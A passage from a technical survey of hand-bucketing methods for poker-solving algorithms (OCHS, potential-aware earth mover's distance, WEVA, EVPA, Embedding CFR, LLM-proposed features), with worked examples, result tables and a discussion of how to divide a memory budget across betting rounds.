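The first cluster consists mostly of low cards, the third mostly of cards between five and ten, and the eighth of pairs of eights or better. Against the first, 4♠4♥ wins 70.2% of the time and T♠J♠ 65.9%. Against the third, the fours are roughly even at 49.6%, while jack-ten wins 67.4% because it usually has the higher cards. Against the eighth, the fours win only 18.0% and jack-ten 31.8%. Their overall E[HS] values, 0.570 and 0.575, are nearly the same despite these differences. A program can recover E[HS] by averaging the eight OCHS numbers, weighting each by the number of hands in its cluster.

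OCHS separates the four starting hands less sharply than earth mover's distance does. The two small pairs are 0.066 apart, but jack-ten is about as far from king-queen (0.098) as from the fours (0.095). OCHS is mainly used on the river, where earth mover's distance gives no information beyond HS. Johanson and colleagues chose eight clusters as a compromise to keep the precomputed tables small, and they think other groupings might work better.

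### Potential-aware abstraction

A histogram of final strengths doesn't show when a hand's strength becomes clear. Two hands on the flop have identical histograms if each will end with a strength of 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, even if the turn card settles the first hand's strength and the second's stays undecided until the river. If the opponent makes a pot-sized all-in bet on the turn with every hand, the first player already knows whether their strength is 0.1 or 0.9, so they fold half the time and earn 0.85 pot on average. The second player calls with an equity of 0.5 and earns 0.5 pot on average.

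Gilpin and colleagues raised this point in 2007 and proposed potential-aware abstraction, which describes a hand by its chances of moving into each bucket of the next round. The obvious version, a histogram over individual future deals, fails for two reasons. There are far too many deals, and two different hands on the same round never lead to the same deal, so every pair of hands would look completely unlike. Histograms over buckets avoid both problems, but the later buckets have to exist first. The algorithm therefore works backwards:

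1. It sorts river hands into 5 clusters by their chance of winning.
2. It gives each turn hand a histogram with 5 bars, one for the chance of reaching each river cluster, and sorts these histograms into 10 clusters.
3. It gives each flop hand a histogram over the 10 turn clusters and forms 20 flop clusters.
4. It gives each starting hand a histogram over the 20 flop clusters and forms the final preflop buckets.

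Each turn cluster reflects what can happen on the river, so a flop hand's histogram over turn clusters reflects both later rounds. In the flop example, the first hand moves into a weak turn cluster half the time and a strong one the other half, while the second always moves into a cluster of undecided hands.

Only the preflop buckets come directly from this pass. For the flop and turn, the program repeats the process once for each bucket of the previous round, including only the deals that can follow from that bucket. For example, if a preflop bucket contains only pairs of aces, its flop buckets depend only on deals in which the player holds two aces.

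The resulting program, GS3, beat GS2 by 0.222 small bets per hand over 25,000 hands. GS2 had grouped hands only by their chance of winning. The win is weak evidence that GS3's buckets were better, because GS3 also solved all four betting rounds together, while GS2 split the game into two phases and solved them separately.

### Adding earth mover's distance

The 2007 algorithm compares histograms by L2 distance, which ignores how similar the next round's buckets are. Suppose two flop hands go into different buckets on only a tenth of turn cards. If those cards put one hand with weak flush draws and the other with slightly better flush draws, the L2 distance is the same as if they had put the second hand with full houses.

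Ganzfried and Sandholm (2014), in *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced L2 with earth mover's distance. Later papers call their method PAAEMD. They call an abstraction distribution-aware if it compares full histograms of strength on the final round, as the method of Johanson and colleagues does, and potential-aware only if it takes every later round into account. Their method also allows a player to forget the buckets of earlier rounds, which the 2007 algorithm did not.

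The new distance costs much more to calculate. River buckets lie along a line from weak to strong, so one pass gives the distance between two turn hands. Turn buckets don't lie along a line. A bucket of draws and a bucket of middling pairs may have the same average strength and still be far apart. To compare two flop hands exactly, a program has to find the cheapest plan for moving probability among turn buckets. If fᵢⱼ is the amount it moves from bucket i to bucket j, and dᵢⱼ the distance between those buckets, the problem is:

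minimise Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ fᵢⱼ = pᵢ, Σᵢ fᵢⱼ = qⱼ and no fᵢⱼ is negative

The distances dᵢⱼ come from the round the program has already clustered. At the time, solving one such problem with a few hundred bars could take a processor several seconds. The usual clustering method, k-means, has to solve one each time it compares a hand with the centre of a bucket, and it compares every hand with every centre many times. With 1,286,792 canonical flop hands and, say, 5,000 buckets, a single pass without shortcuts requires 6.4 billion distances, or about 200 years of processor time at one second each.

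Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore approximate the distance with a heuristic. The notes to an open-source implementation, *Potential Aware Abstraction In Texas Hold em Poker*, point out that the heuristic is needed only if the histograms have many bars and most are empty. This is true of flop hands, because only 47 turn cards can follow, so at most 47 of the 5,000 bars can be non-empty.

The natural way to exploit the empty bars is a greedy rule that takes each non-empty bar in turn and moves its probability to the nearest destination with room left. This always produces a workable plan, so its average move is never shorter than the true distance, but it can be longer. Suppose half the probability is at bar 4 and half at bar 7, and half must end up at bar 1 and half at bar 5. If the greedy rule starts with bar 4, it fills bar 5, the nearest destination, and must then move bar 7's probability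 to bar 1. The average move is (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 bars, whereas moving 4 to 1 and 7 to 5 gives an average of only 2.5.

The choice between distribution-aware and potential-aware methods matters mainly on the flop. On the turn, only one round remains, so final-round histograms contain everything a potential-aware method could use. Before the flop, many programs keep all 169 classes separate. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments on no-limit Texas hold'em, the potential-aware method with earth mover's distance outperformed the distribution-aware method, which had been the best earlier approach.

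A year later Sandholm called this the leading practical algorithm for information abstraction. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) still calls it the state of the art in this line of work. The paper also says it produced the card buckets for Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em.

### Few buckets or many

A more detailed description of a hand doesn't guarantee better buckets. In *Expectation-Based Versus Potential-Aware Automated Abstraction in Imperfect Information Games*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) compared buckets based on the average chance of winning with potential-aware ones, varying the number of buckets. They proposed testing the resulting strategies against each other, against an equilibrium of the real game, and against a best response. Buckets based on the average gave stronger strategies when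 there were few buckets. As the number grew, the potential-aware strategies became equally strong and then stronger.

A likely reason is that average strength is the most important fact about a hand, and a few buckets can capture little else. A program that uses a bucket to separate draws from made hands has to group weaker made hands with stronger ones. In the four-hand example, clustering by earth mover's distance into two buckets puts fours and sixes together, although their E[HS] differs by 0.063. With a few more buckets, it could separate fours from sixes as well.

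Johanson and colleagues later tested the newer measures in limit hold'em. They built abstract games of nearly equal size, each with about 57.3 million information sets, and had the resulting strategies play 10 million hands against each other, which made the win rates accurate to about 1.1 mbb/g. In one group of games, the preflop was lossless, each later round had 9,000 buckets, and players forgot their earlier buckets. In that group, earth mover's distance on the first three rounds beat nested percentile buckets by 15.5 mbb/g, with both using percentile buckets on the river. Switching the river buckets to OCHS beat the version without it by 6.7 mbb/g.

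In the other group, players remembered their earlier buckets, so the program had to split each bucket into just ten on the following round. Earth mover's distance won by only 1.9 mbb/g, and OCHS on the first three rounds lost to percentile buckets by 14.3 mbb/g. The two groups differ in what players remember, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of buckets. But it fits the 2008 result, and so does the finding that exploitability fell faster with the newer measures as the abstract games grew.

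### What the cards alone leave out

All measures based on overall strength assume that the opponent is equally likely to hold any possible hand. This is rarely true after some betting, because players fold many weak hands and raise with many strong ones. The hands an opponent may still hold, together with their probabilities, are called the opponent's range.

Leduc hold'em shows how much the opponent's range can matter. If a player holds a king and the public card is a jack, the opponent has a jack, one of two queens or the other king. The player beats the queens, ties with the king and loses to the jack, which makes a pair. If the public card is a queen instead, the player beats the two jacks, ties with the king and loses to the queen. HS is 0.625 in both cases. But if the opponent raised before the public card appeared, and does so only with queens and kings, the player's equity rises to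 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83, in the first case and falls to 0.25 in the second. Facing a pot-sized bet with no more betting to come, the player should call when the public card is the jack and fold when it is the queen.

A solver that sorts final-round hands by their chance of winning keeps these two hands together, however many buckets it has. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't separate them either, because the player held a king throughout. Gilpin and colleagues state that their 2007 algorithm would find a lossless abstraction with unlimited buckets. The Leduc example counts against that, because the algorithm's last step sorts hands by their chance of winning.

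*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* calculates the maximum number of Texas hold'em hands that such measures can distinguish. It groups river hands by their exact rates of winning, tying and losing, and hands on earlier rounds by their exact chances of reaching each later group. E[HS] and both potential-aware methods can only produce coarser groupings than this one. The flop has 1,137,132 classes, close to its 1,286,792 canonical hands. The turn has 2,337,912 classes for 55 million canonical hands, and the river has only 20,687 for 2.4 billion. The average river class therefore contains about 117,000 canonical hands, which these measures can't separate however many buckets are used. Also grouping river hands by their classes on earlier rounds raises the river total to 638,585,633, still about a quarter of the canonical hands.

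OCHS avoids this limit because its eight strengths can differ for two hands whose overall strength is equal. But it treats every hand within a cluster as equally likely, and the clusters are fixed before play begins. A program that computes part of its strategy during play can also use information from the betting. In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm solve the part of the game that the players have reached, after the betting has narrowed both ranges.

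Lu also points out that strength captures the public cards only indirectly. A board of 7♣8♣9♣ makes many straights and flushes possible, while K♣K♠2♥ offers no draws, so a player with the same HS on both boards should play them differently. One remedy is to sort the public cards into buckets first, then divide the hands within each bucket by strength.

Finally, a player's own cards make some opposing hands impossible, which poker players call blocking. The HS calculation excludes those hands, leaving 990 possible ones, but the resulting number doesn't show which hands were excluded. Suppose the board is K♥9♥4♥7♣2♦ and the player holds either A♥Q♣ or A♠Q♣. Neither makes a pair or a flush. The opponent could hold any of 45 flushes against A♠Q♣, nine of them with the ace, but only 36 against A♥Q♣, none with the ace. A bluff with A♥Q♣ is therefore less likely to run into the best hand. The two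 hands differ in HS by only 6.5 / 990, less than 0.007, so percentile buckets a hundredth wide would usually put them together.

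## Grouping hands by the value a solver assigns them

A solver's results reflect how the players bet, which card features leave out. For each hand at each decision, the solver can compute an expected value (EV), the average amount the hand wins if both players follow the solver's current strategies. A program can group hands by these values instead of by their cards.

*Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2025) gives an example with a flop of K♠9♦5♦ and 500 chips in the pot. K♥Q♠ has a pair of kings, while J♦T♦ needs another card to make a flush or a straight. By the paper's estimates, the two hands win almost the same amount over the whole deal, 313 and 317 chips. But if the player bets 165 chips and the opponent raises to 995, the pair loses 186 chips on average and the draw wins 460. A program that also compared values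 at later decisions would separate these two hands, which it would merge if it compared only their current values.

Computing exact values requires solving the game, which is the task buckets are meant to make feasible. A program can instead compute rough values quickly or learn to estimate them in advance.

### WEVA: a short solve before the buckets

*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* computes rough values with a method called Warm-up Expected Value-based Abstraction, or WEVA. It works on a subgame, which is the part of a game that remains after a given point, such as the betting on the river. It has four steps:

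1. The program runs W iterations of CFR on the subgame without any buckets. W can be as low as 10.
2. It takes the average strategy from those iterations and computes every hand's EV at every decision point, or node.
3. It multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the depth of the node, and sorts the resulting lists of numbers into K buckets. For this it uses k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out the starting centres.
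4. It solves the subgame from the beginning with K buckets, for T iterations.

If node nᵢ lies at depth dᵢ, the list for hand h is:

f(h) = [ w(d₀) · EV(h, n₀), w(d₁) · EV(h, n₁), … ]

The weights are 5 for the first decision, 1 for the next level, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and so on. Since k-means uses squared distances, a gap between two hands at the first decision counts 25 times as much as an equal gap at one node on the next level. But there are many later nodes, so hands with equal values at the first decision can still end up in different buckets. Each hand then stays in its bucket for the whole subgame.

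Ten iterations leave CFR far from an equilibrium, but the ranking of the hands settles much earlier than the strategy does. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of hands, and d is the difference between a hand's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. In all three test games, the ranking after ten iterations had a ρ above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000, even though the strategies' exploitability was still orders of magnitude above its final level. The early ranking is probably accurate because strong hands win more than weak ones against almost any way of playing, even when the estimates of how much each hand wins are still inaccurate.

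With 1,081 hands on the river, a ρ of 0.996 means that hands are typically about 28 places from their final position. This error matters much more with 200 buckets than with 20, because the average bucket then holds only five hands instead of 54.

### What the warm-up costs

The figure of 1,081 is the number of pairs that the 47 cards outside the board can form. Each warm-up iteration has to process all of these hands, while each later iteration processes only K buckets. With W = 10, T = 2,000 and K = 200, the extra work is:

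(W × 1,081) / (T × K) = 10,810 / 400,000 ≈ 2.7%

The same formula gives 27% for 20 buckets, because the main solve takes much less time. With W = 500 and 200 buckets, it gives 135%, so the warm-up takes longer than the main solve.

Ten warm-up iterations and a 200-bucket solve together take about as much computation as 380 iterations without buckets, or 19% of a full 2,000-iteration solve. The published comparisons cover only bucketed strategies, so they do not show whether using buckets works better than running 380 iterations of ordinary CFR.

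### Results on three games

The experiments use three games, each less like ordinary poker than the last. The first is the river of no-limit hold'em, with bets of half the pot, the pot or twice the pot. The second is double-board hold'em, which gives each player two private cards and has two boards of five public cards. The winner on each board takes half the pot. The third game has 500 abstract hands and no cards. Each possible ending of the betting has its own random payoff of +1 or −1 for every pair of opposing hands.

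The table gives exploitability in thousandths, measured as a share of the pot in the two hold'em games. Each figure is an average over ten random boards or payoff tables. "Rank" sorts hands by their position in the order of strength, and "two ranks" uses a hand's position on each board separately.

| Game | Grouping | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River endgame | Equity | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.89 |
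| | Rank | 5.41 | 3.37 | 2.02 |
| | First value only, W = 50 | 5.15 | 3.23 | 2.20 |
| | WEVA, W = 10 | 4.84 | 2.79 | 2.02 |
| | WEVA, W = 50 | 4.92 | 2.61 | 1.71 |
| | WEVA, W = 500 | 5.02 | 2.44 | 1.43 |
| Double-board | Equity | 9.83 | 5.64 | 1.81 |
| | Rank | 72.61 | 55.61 | 16.98 |
| | Two ranks | 16.88 | 2.72 | 0.58 |
| | WEVA, W = 10 | 8.04 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| | WEVA, W = 500 | 7.62 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
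| Random payoffs | Equity | 31.00 | 27.85 | 16.85 |
| | First value only, W = 50 | 43.63 | 35.54 | 7.84 |
| | WEVA, W = 10 | 22.84 | 13.81 | 2.88 |
| | WEVA, W = 500 | 24.17 | 14.40 | 2.84 |

On the ordinary river, equity is hard to beat because all hands can be ranked from weakest to strongest. With ten warm-up iterations, WEVA lowers exploitability relative to equity by 9% at 20 buckets, where the margins of error overlap, and by 16% at 50. At 200 buckets it does 7% worse than equity. It also does worse with a different variant of CFR, scoring 2.09 against equity's 1.94. With a longer warm-up (W = 500), its exploitability is 24% lower than equity's. This pattern is consistent with ranking errors that are large compared with a bucket of five hands.

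In double-board hold'em, a single number describes a hand poorly. Suppose one hand beats 90% of opposing hands on the first board and 10% on the second, while another beats 50% on each. Both win half the pot on average against a random hand. Now suppose the pot is one unit and the opponent bets one unit, but only with hands that beat 70% of others on each board. A player who calls with the first hand wins one board and collects half of the three-unit pot, for a profit of 0.5 units after subtracting the call. A player who calls with the second hand loses both boards and the one unit. With 200 buckets, grouping hands by WEVA results in 80% to 86% lower exploitability than grouping them by equity.

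Grouping by two ranks requires knowing that the game has two boards. It does worse than equity at 20 buckets and better at 50 and 200, much as potential-aware features did in the earlier comparisons. WEVA was not designed for this game, but it beats grouping by two ranks at every size.

In the random game, payoffs at one ending are unrelated to payoffs at another. A hand's value at the first decision is therefore a poor guide to how a player should continue, and grouping by that value alone does worse than grouping by equity at 20 and 50 buckets. Grouping by the values from every node gives 83% lower exploitability than grouping by equity at 200 buckets. Ten iterations are enough, and 500 bring almost no further improvement.

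### An ace that blocks the best flush

*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* attributes WEVA's advantage on the ordinary river at least partly to blockers, although no experiment isolates their effect. In its example, the board is 7♥9♥Q♥3♦K♣ and the player holds A♥2♠. The hand is weak, with no pair, but because the player holds the A♥, the opponent cannot have the ace-high flush, the best possible hand on this board.

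A♠2♣ has no heart but nearly the same hand strength (0.299 against 0.302), so grouping by equity would usually merge the two hands, as with the ace-queen hands in the earlier example. Merging them is a problem when the player bluffs.

Suppose the opponent has either a flush or one of 45 hands that make a single pair and contain no ace or deuce, with every combination equally likely. Suppose also that the opponent calls a pot-sized bet with every flush and folds every pair. Checking wins nothing, because even the pairs beat ace-high. A bluff wins one pot when the opponent folds and loses one when the opponent calls:

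| Player's hand | Flushes that call | Pairs that fold | Average profit from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A♠2♣ | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| A♥2♠ | 36 | 45 | (45 − 36) / 81 ≈ 0.11 pot |

The ace of hearts makes a break-even bluff profitable. An opponent who adapted would also call with some pairs, but A♥2♠ would still be the better bluffing hand. The difference appears in the EV after the player bets, which is one of the numbers in WEVA's list.

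### Where the warm-up fits

The warm-up must store regrets for every hand at every node, so the whole unabstracted subgame must fit in memory. This rules out applying WEVA to all of no-limit hold'em at once. The method also requires that a program can list all private hands at the start, and that no later chance event changes the players' private information. River endgames meet these conditions. The proposed use for WEVA is in programs that solve one subgame at a time during play, which could build new buckets for each subgame.

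### EVPA: learning the values in advance

Expected-Value Pruning and Abstraction (EVPA), Li and Huang's 2025 method, replaces the warm-up with ten neural networks. Each network uses the public information and the player's own cards to estimate the value of a hand at a decision under near-equilibrium play. The networks do not take the two players' ranges as input, whereas WEVA's warm-up uses the ranges of the subgame being solved.

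Each network trained on at least 10 billion examples, which took four days. The examples came from subgames solved by a replica of DeepStack, a 2017 no-limit program that re-solves the game during play with the help of neural networks. Training the replica took another 70 days.

EVPA merges two hands with the same public cards and betting if their values are close now and remain close as the betting continues. For each node, it averages the ten estimates and multiplies the result by

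1 / (pot × max(n, 0.2))

where n is the number of actions since the start of the subgame. Apart from the division by the pot, the weights are 5, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, almost the same as the ones WEVA later used. K-means++ then forms the buckets, and the whole process takes less than a second.

Li and Huang argue that hands with similar values throughout the subgame will have similar strategies. This is plausible but not guaranteed. If betting earns the same as checking with each of two hands, an equilibrium may have the player always bet one and always check the other.

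EVPA also uses its networks to remove actions that look clearly bad. Li and Huang tested this pruning with no buckets, with 169 buckets and with 30 buckets, and measured computing effort by the number of visits to information sets. In river subgames, the 30-bucket version was 54% less exploitable than the 169-bucket version after a million visits. After ten million, the 169-bucket version was 47% less exploitable than the version without buckets. After a hundred million, the version without buckets was the least exploitable.

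In these tests, buckets helped when time was short but hurt when there was plenty of it. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from grouping hands by value, because they don't include equity buckets of the same size. The WEVA experiments include that comparison.

### Weights instead of buckets

Bucketing treats two hands as either identical or unrelated. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares A♠9♠ on a flop of 9♥J♠Q♠ with A♠T♠ on a flop of T♥J♠Q♠. Each hand has a pair and needs one more spade for a flush. But the king of spades would give only the second hand a straight flush, so the hands are similar but not equivalent.

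Their algorithm, Embedding CFR, gives each hand a set of weights over m shared strategies, called advisors. The weights φ₁(h), …, φₘ(h) add up to 1, and the player chooses action a with probability

σ(h, a) = Σₚ φₚ(h) · σₚ(a)

where σₚ(a) is the probability of action a under advisor p. Suppose one advisor calls 80% of the time and another calls 20%. A hand with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 calls 62% of the time, and a similar hand with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 calls 56%. An ordinary bucket is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

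The solver divides regrets in the same proportions. If the first hand has a regret of 10 for calling, the solver adds 7 to the first advisor's total and 3 to the second's. The solver then updates each advisor's strategy by regret matching. It stores regrets and strategies only for the advisors, so the tables are the same size as those for m buckets.

This method gets its information from the cards, unlike WEVA and EVPA. A neural network learns to predict a hand's win, tie and loss rates for the current round and earlier rounds. The m outputs of one of its inner layers add up to 1 and serve as the weights. The program computes them as needed because a table covering every hand would be too large.

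Fu and colleagues tested Embedding CFR on Numeral211 hold'em, a limit game with a 40-card deck and three betting rounds. They kept the first round lossless and allowed 225 buckets or advisors in the second and 396 in the third. They compared it with buckets based on E[HS], potential-aware buckets with earth mover's distance, and KrwEmd, a method that also uses a hand's strength in earlier rounds. Embedding CFR reached clearly lower exploitability than all three, which differed little from one another.

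The third round has 1,096,680 raw hands, and suit symmetry reduces them by at most a factor of 24, so there must be at least 45,695 lossless classes. The paper gives 3,957, which would make 396 a tenth of the total. The compression was therefore more than ten times as severe as the paper's count implies.

The comparison holds memory and iterations equal, but not time. An ordinary solver updates one bucket for each hand, while Embedding CFR may update all m advisors and must also run the network. Fu and colleagues prove that an advisor's regret falls when that advisor alone determines the play. They don't prove this for all the advisors acting together, and they give no bound on exploitability in the real game.

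*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) also uses a neural network to assign probabilities to groups, but then places each information set in its most likely group. This produces an ordinary game tree that CFR can search. The network learns from complete records of play and groups information sets that behave alike, for example because they lead to similar future states. The method covers only games without chance events, so it cannot yet handle the deal of the cards in poker.

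### Features from text

In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm treat records of play as text in which each deal or action is a word. GloVe, a standard language-processing method, gives similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, and k-means can then group the words by these numbers. Since the records include bets as well as cards, the numbers can reflect how players bet with each hand.

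In one test, the researchers used a simple poker game with 256 different cards, numbered from 0, and generated a billion deals from its equilibrium, which required solving the game first. The method had no information about the order of the cards, but the nearest neighbours it found for card 127 were all between 119 and 126. Across the researchers' experiments, the method's abstractions were effective but did not outperform methods designed for a particular game.

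*Abstraction Agent* instead groups hands using a large language model's general knowledge, and requires no hand evaluator or solver. The model receives a description of the rules and proposes features, typically three to eight, each scored from 0 to 1. It also describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean for each feature. One poker feature is blocker value, where 0 means that a hand blocks nothing and 1 means that it blocks several strong hands. The model then scores the hands in batches of 20 to 30. Ordinary code removes features that barely vary or nearly duplicate another, and k-means forms the buckets.

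The main test uses two turn endgames that the developers of Libratus had released. The table gives average exploitability as a fraction of the pot over ten runs with the language model GPT-5.5:

| Turn board | K | Agent | E[HS] | Agent / E[HS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-9-9-T | 20 | 0.0437 | 0.0335 | 1.30 |
| | 50 | 0.0142 | 0.0192 | 0.74 |
| | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0098 | 0.36 |
| T-6-A-7 | 20 | 0.1359 | 0.1088 | 1.25 |
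| | 50 | 0.0483 | 0.0592 | 0.82 |
| | 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0256 | 0.40 |

The agent is about 28% more exploitable than one that uses E[HS] with 20 buckets, but 22% less exploitable with 50 and 62% less with 100. Again, the more detailed description helps only when there are enough buckets.

E[HS] is a weak baseline on the turn because it does not separate draws from made hands. At 50 buckets, potential-aware grouping had an exploitability of 0.0053 on the first board and 0.0254 on the second, so the agent's strategies were 2.7 and 1.9 times as exploitable. This potential-aware version was simple, describing each hand only by the mean and standard deviation of its strength on the river. The language model's scores are therefore a poor substitute for exact calculations in hold'em, where those calculations are easy.

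The test excludes WEVA on the grounds that CFR iterations on the unabstracted turn game would be infeasible. However, computing exact exploitability required a best-response calculation over the same game. Ten warm-up iterations would need more memory than that calculation, but would not obviously take too long.

The results also depend heavily on the language model. With 100 buckets, Llama-3.3-70B produced strategies 1.07 and 1.36 times as exploitable as those from E[HS] on the two boards, while Qwen-2.5-32B's were 1.96 and 3.70 times as exploitable. Both models also did worse than E[HS] with 50 buckets.

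It is less clear which features matter. Removing blocker value changed the buckets more than removing almost any other feature. The researchers measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The index was 0.76 without blocker value, but it averaged only 0.77 between two complete runs of the method. The change is therefore about the same size as the ordinary variation between runs, and this result does not show whether blocker value lowered exploitability.

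GPT-5.5 has presumably learned a lot about poker strategy from its training text. To test whether the method works without such knowledge, the researchers invented a betting game, ROVER Trials, in which players bet on a race between vehicles before and after learning the terrain. Some vehicles are reliable everywhere, while others are excellent on one terrain and ordinary on the rest. With 30 buckets, the agent's strategies were 34% less exploitable than those from grouping vehicles by expected distance. The agent did about 8% better than a grouping that also used the variation in distance, but this difference was within the margin of error.

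## Dividing a memory budget among buckets and betting rounds

A detailed description of a hand helps only if the program has enough buckets to use it, and memory limits the number of buckets. The designer has to decide how to divide that memory among the betting rounds and whether players in the abstract game must remember their earlier buckets. In one experiment on limit hold'em, moving memory from the river to earlier rounds cut exploitability from 89.8 to 64.8 mbb/g without making the abstract game larger.

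### Sorting billions of hands

Most recent programs form their buckets with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each hand to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its hands. The grouping eventually stops changing, but it can be a poor one if the centres start in the wrong places, such as two inside the same natural group.

The k-means++ version makes this less likely by spreading out the starting centres. It picks one hand at random as the first centre, then picks each further hand with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. Suppose three hands have strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the first centre is at 0.1. The squared distances of the other two are 0.01 and 0.64, so the hand at 0.9 becomes the second centre with a probability of 0.64 / 0.65, or 98%. Johanson and colleagues also restart the procedure several times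 to get better buckets.

The larger difficulty is the number of comparisons needed to sort the 2,428,287,420 canonical river hands into buckets, which can number from a thousand to more than a million. With 9,000 buckets, one pass without shortcuts takes 2.2 × 10¹³ distance calculations, or two and a half days at 100 million a second.

The triangle inequality makes most of these calculations unnecessary. It says that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. If a hand is 0.03 from its current centre, and another centre is 0.10 from that one, the hand must be at least 0.07 from the other centre. The program can rule out the other centre without measuring the distance. In general, a hand h with current centre c can skip any centre c′ for which

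d(c, c′) ≥ 2 · d(h, c)

The 9,000 centres form only about 40 million pairs, so calculating the distances between centres takes relatively little computation. The shortcut never changes the result if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, but a fast approximation to earth mover's distance may not obey it.

### Remembering or forgetting earlier buckets

A game has perfect recall if players remember everything they have seen and done. In an abstract game with perfect recall, two river hands can share a bucket only if they also shared one on every earlier round. The program therefore builds the buckets in stages. It might cluster the starting hands into ten buckets, then separately cluster the flop hands that follow from each of the ten, and continue the same way for the turn and river. If every clustering produces ten buckets, the program solves 1,111 small clustering problems and ends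 up with 10,000 river buckets.

The splits need not be equal. In their 2007 work on clustering, Gilpin and Sandholm used integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number choices, to decide how many new buckets each existing bucket should get. If pᵢ is the probability of reaching bucket i, and cᵢ(kᵢ) is the clustering error left after splitting it into kᵢ parts, the problem is:

minimise Σᵢ pᵢ · cᵢ(kᵢ), where Σᵢ kᵢ ≤ K

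Suppose two preflop buckets are equally likely and there is room for four flop buckets. Giving the first preflop bucket one, two or three flop buckets leaves an error of 4, 3 or 2.5. For the second, the errors are 10, 4 and 1. Giving each preflop bucket two flop buckets leaves a total error of 7, while giving one to the first and three to the second leaves 5. Johanson and colleagues kept to equal splits in their experiments.

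In the version of imperfect recall common in poker, players forget their earlier buckets but remember the betting. The program clusters all the hands of a round together, whatever buckets they were in before. This takes more computation, because it has to consider every centre on the round instead of ten, but the program can place its buckets more efficiently.

Suppose there are two starting buckets, weak and strong, and each splits in two on the river. Weak starting hands end up with strengths between 0 and 0.8, and strong ones between 0.2 and 1. Halving each range gives buckets covering 0–0.4, 0.4–0.8, 0.2–0.6 and 0.6–1, which overlap and are each 0.4 wide. A program that ignores the starting bucket can instead divide the full range from 0 to 1 into four buckets that don't overlap, each 0.25 wide. It then measures current strength more precisely, but no longer records whether the hand started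 weak or strong.

### What a bucket costs

The memory a solver needs depends on the number of information sets, which is not the same as the number of buckets. Each bucket needs its own probabilities at every point in the betting where a player may have to act:

information sets = Σ (buckets in the round × decision points in the round)

In limit hold'em, the preflop round has 8 decision points and can end in 7 ways with both players still in. Each later round has 10 decision points and 9 such endings for every betting sequence that reaches it. The flop therefore has 7 × 10 = 70 decision points, the turn has 7 × 9 × 10 = 630, and the river has 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670.

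Johanson and colleagues compared three abstractions of almost equal size. The first had perfect recall and split every bucket into ten on each new round, giving 10-100-1,000-10,000 buckets. The second had imperfect recall but the same number of buckets on each round, so the two share the middle columns below. The third had imperfect recall and 169-9,000-9,000-9,000 buckets.

| Round | Decision points | Buckets | Information sets | Buckets, redistributed | Information sets, redistributed |
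|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 8 | 10 | 80 | 169 | 1,352 |
| Flop | 70 | 100 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 630,000 |
| Turn | 630 | 1,000 | 630,000 | 9,000 | 5,670,000 |
| River | 5,670 | 10,000 | 56,700,000 | 9,000 | 51,030,000 |
| Total | | | 57,337,080 | | 57,331,352 |

(The paper prints 700 information sets for the flop instead of 7,000, which makes its total 6,300 too low.)

Storing two eight-byte numbers for each action takes about 2.4 gigabytes in any of these games. With 10,000 river buckets, the river accounts for 99% of that. One river bucket uses as much memory as 9 turn buckets, 81 flop buckets or 708 preflop buckets. Johanson and colleagues give the preflop figure as 567, which would be right if the first round had ten decision points instead of eight.

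Removing 1,000 of the 10,000 river buckets frees memory for 5.67 million information sets. That is enough to add 8,000 buckets on the turn, add 8,900 on the flop, and keep all 169 classes of starting hand separate preflop. The flop then has 90 times as many buckets as before.

Perfect recall rules out this trade because the number of buckets on early rounds multiplies the number on later ones. With 169 preflop buckets, the budget leaves room to split each bucket into only about four on each later round. Even that gives 169 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 10,816 river buckets and a game of 63 million information sets, slightly over the budget.

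### Forgetting pays when the memory moves

All three abstractions used earth mover's distance for the first three rounds and strength against eight groups of opposing hands for the river. The table gives exploitability in the real game:

| Recall | Total buckets by round | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10-100-1,000-10,000 | 84.0 |
| Imperfect | 10-100-1,000-10,000 | 89.8 |
| Imperfect | 169-9,000-9,000-9,000 | 64.8 |

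With the number of buckets on each round unchanged, forgetting made exploitability 7% worse. Moving memory to earlier rounds made it 23% better than with perfect recall. The gain therefore came from the extra early buckets, which fit in the memory budget only with forgetting.

These strategies come from CFR-BR, a variant of CFR that looks for the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allows. CFR-BR is guaranteed to approach that strategy only under perfect recall, so 89.8 and 64.8 are upper limits on the lowest exploitability each abstraction allows. The 7% loss is less certain than the 23% improvement because a better strategy might exist in the abstraction that scored 89.8. The redistribution also changed every round at once, so the experiment doesn't show which round's new buckets helped most.

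### The theoretical price

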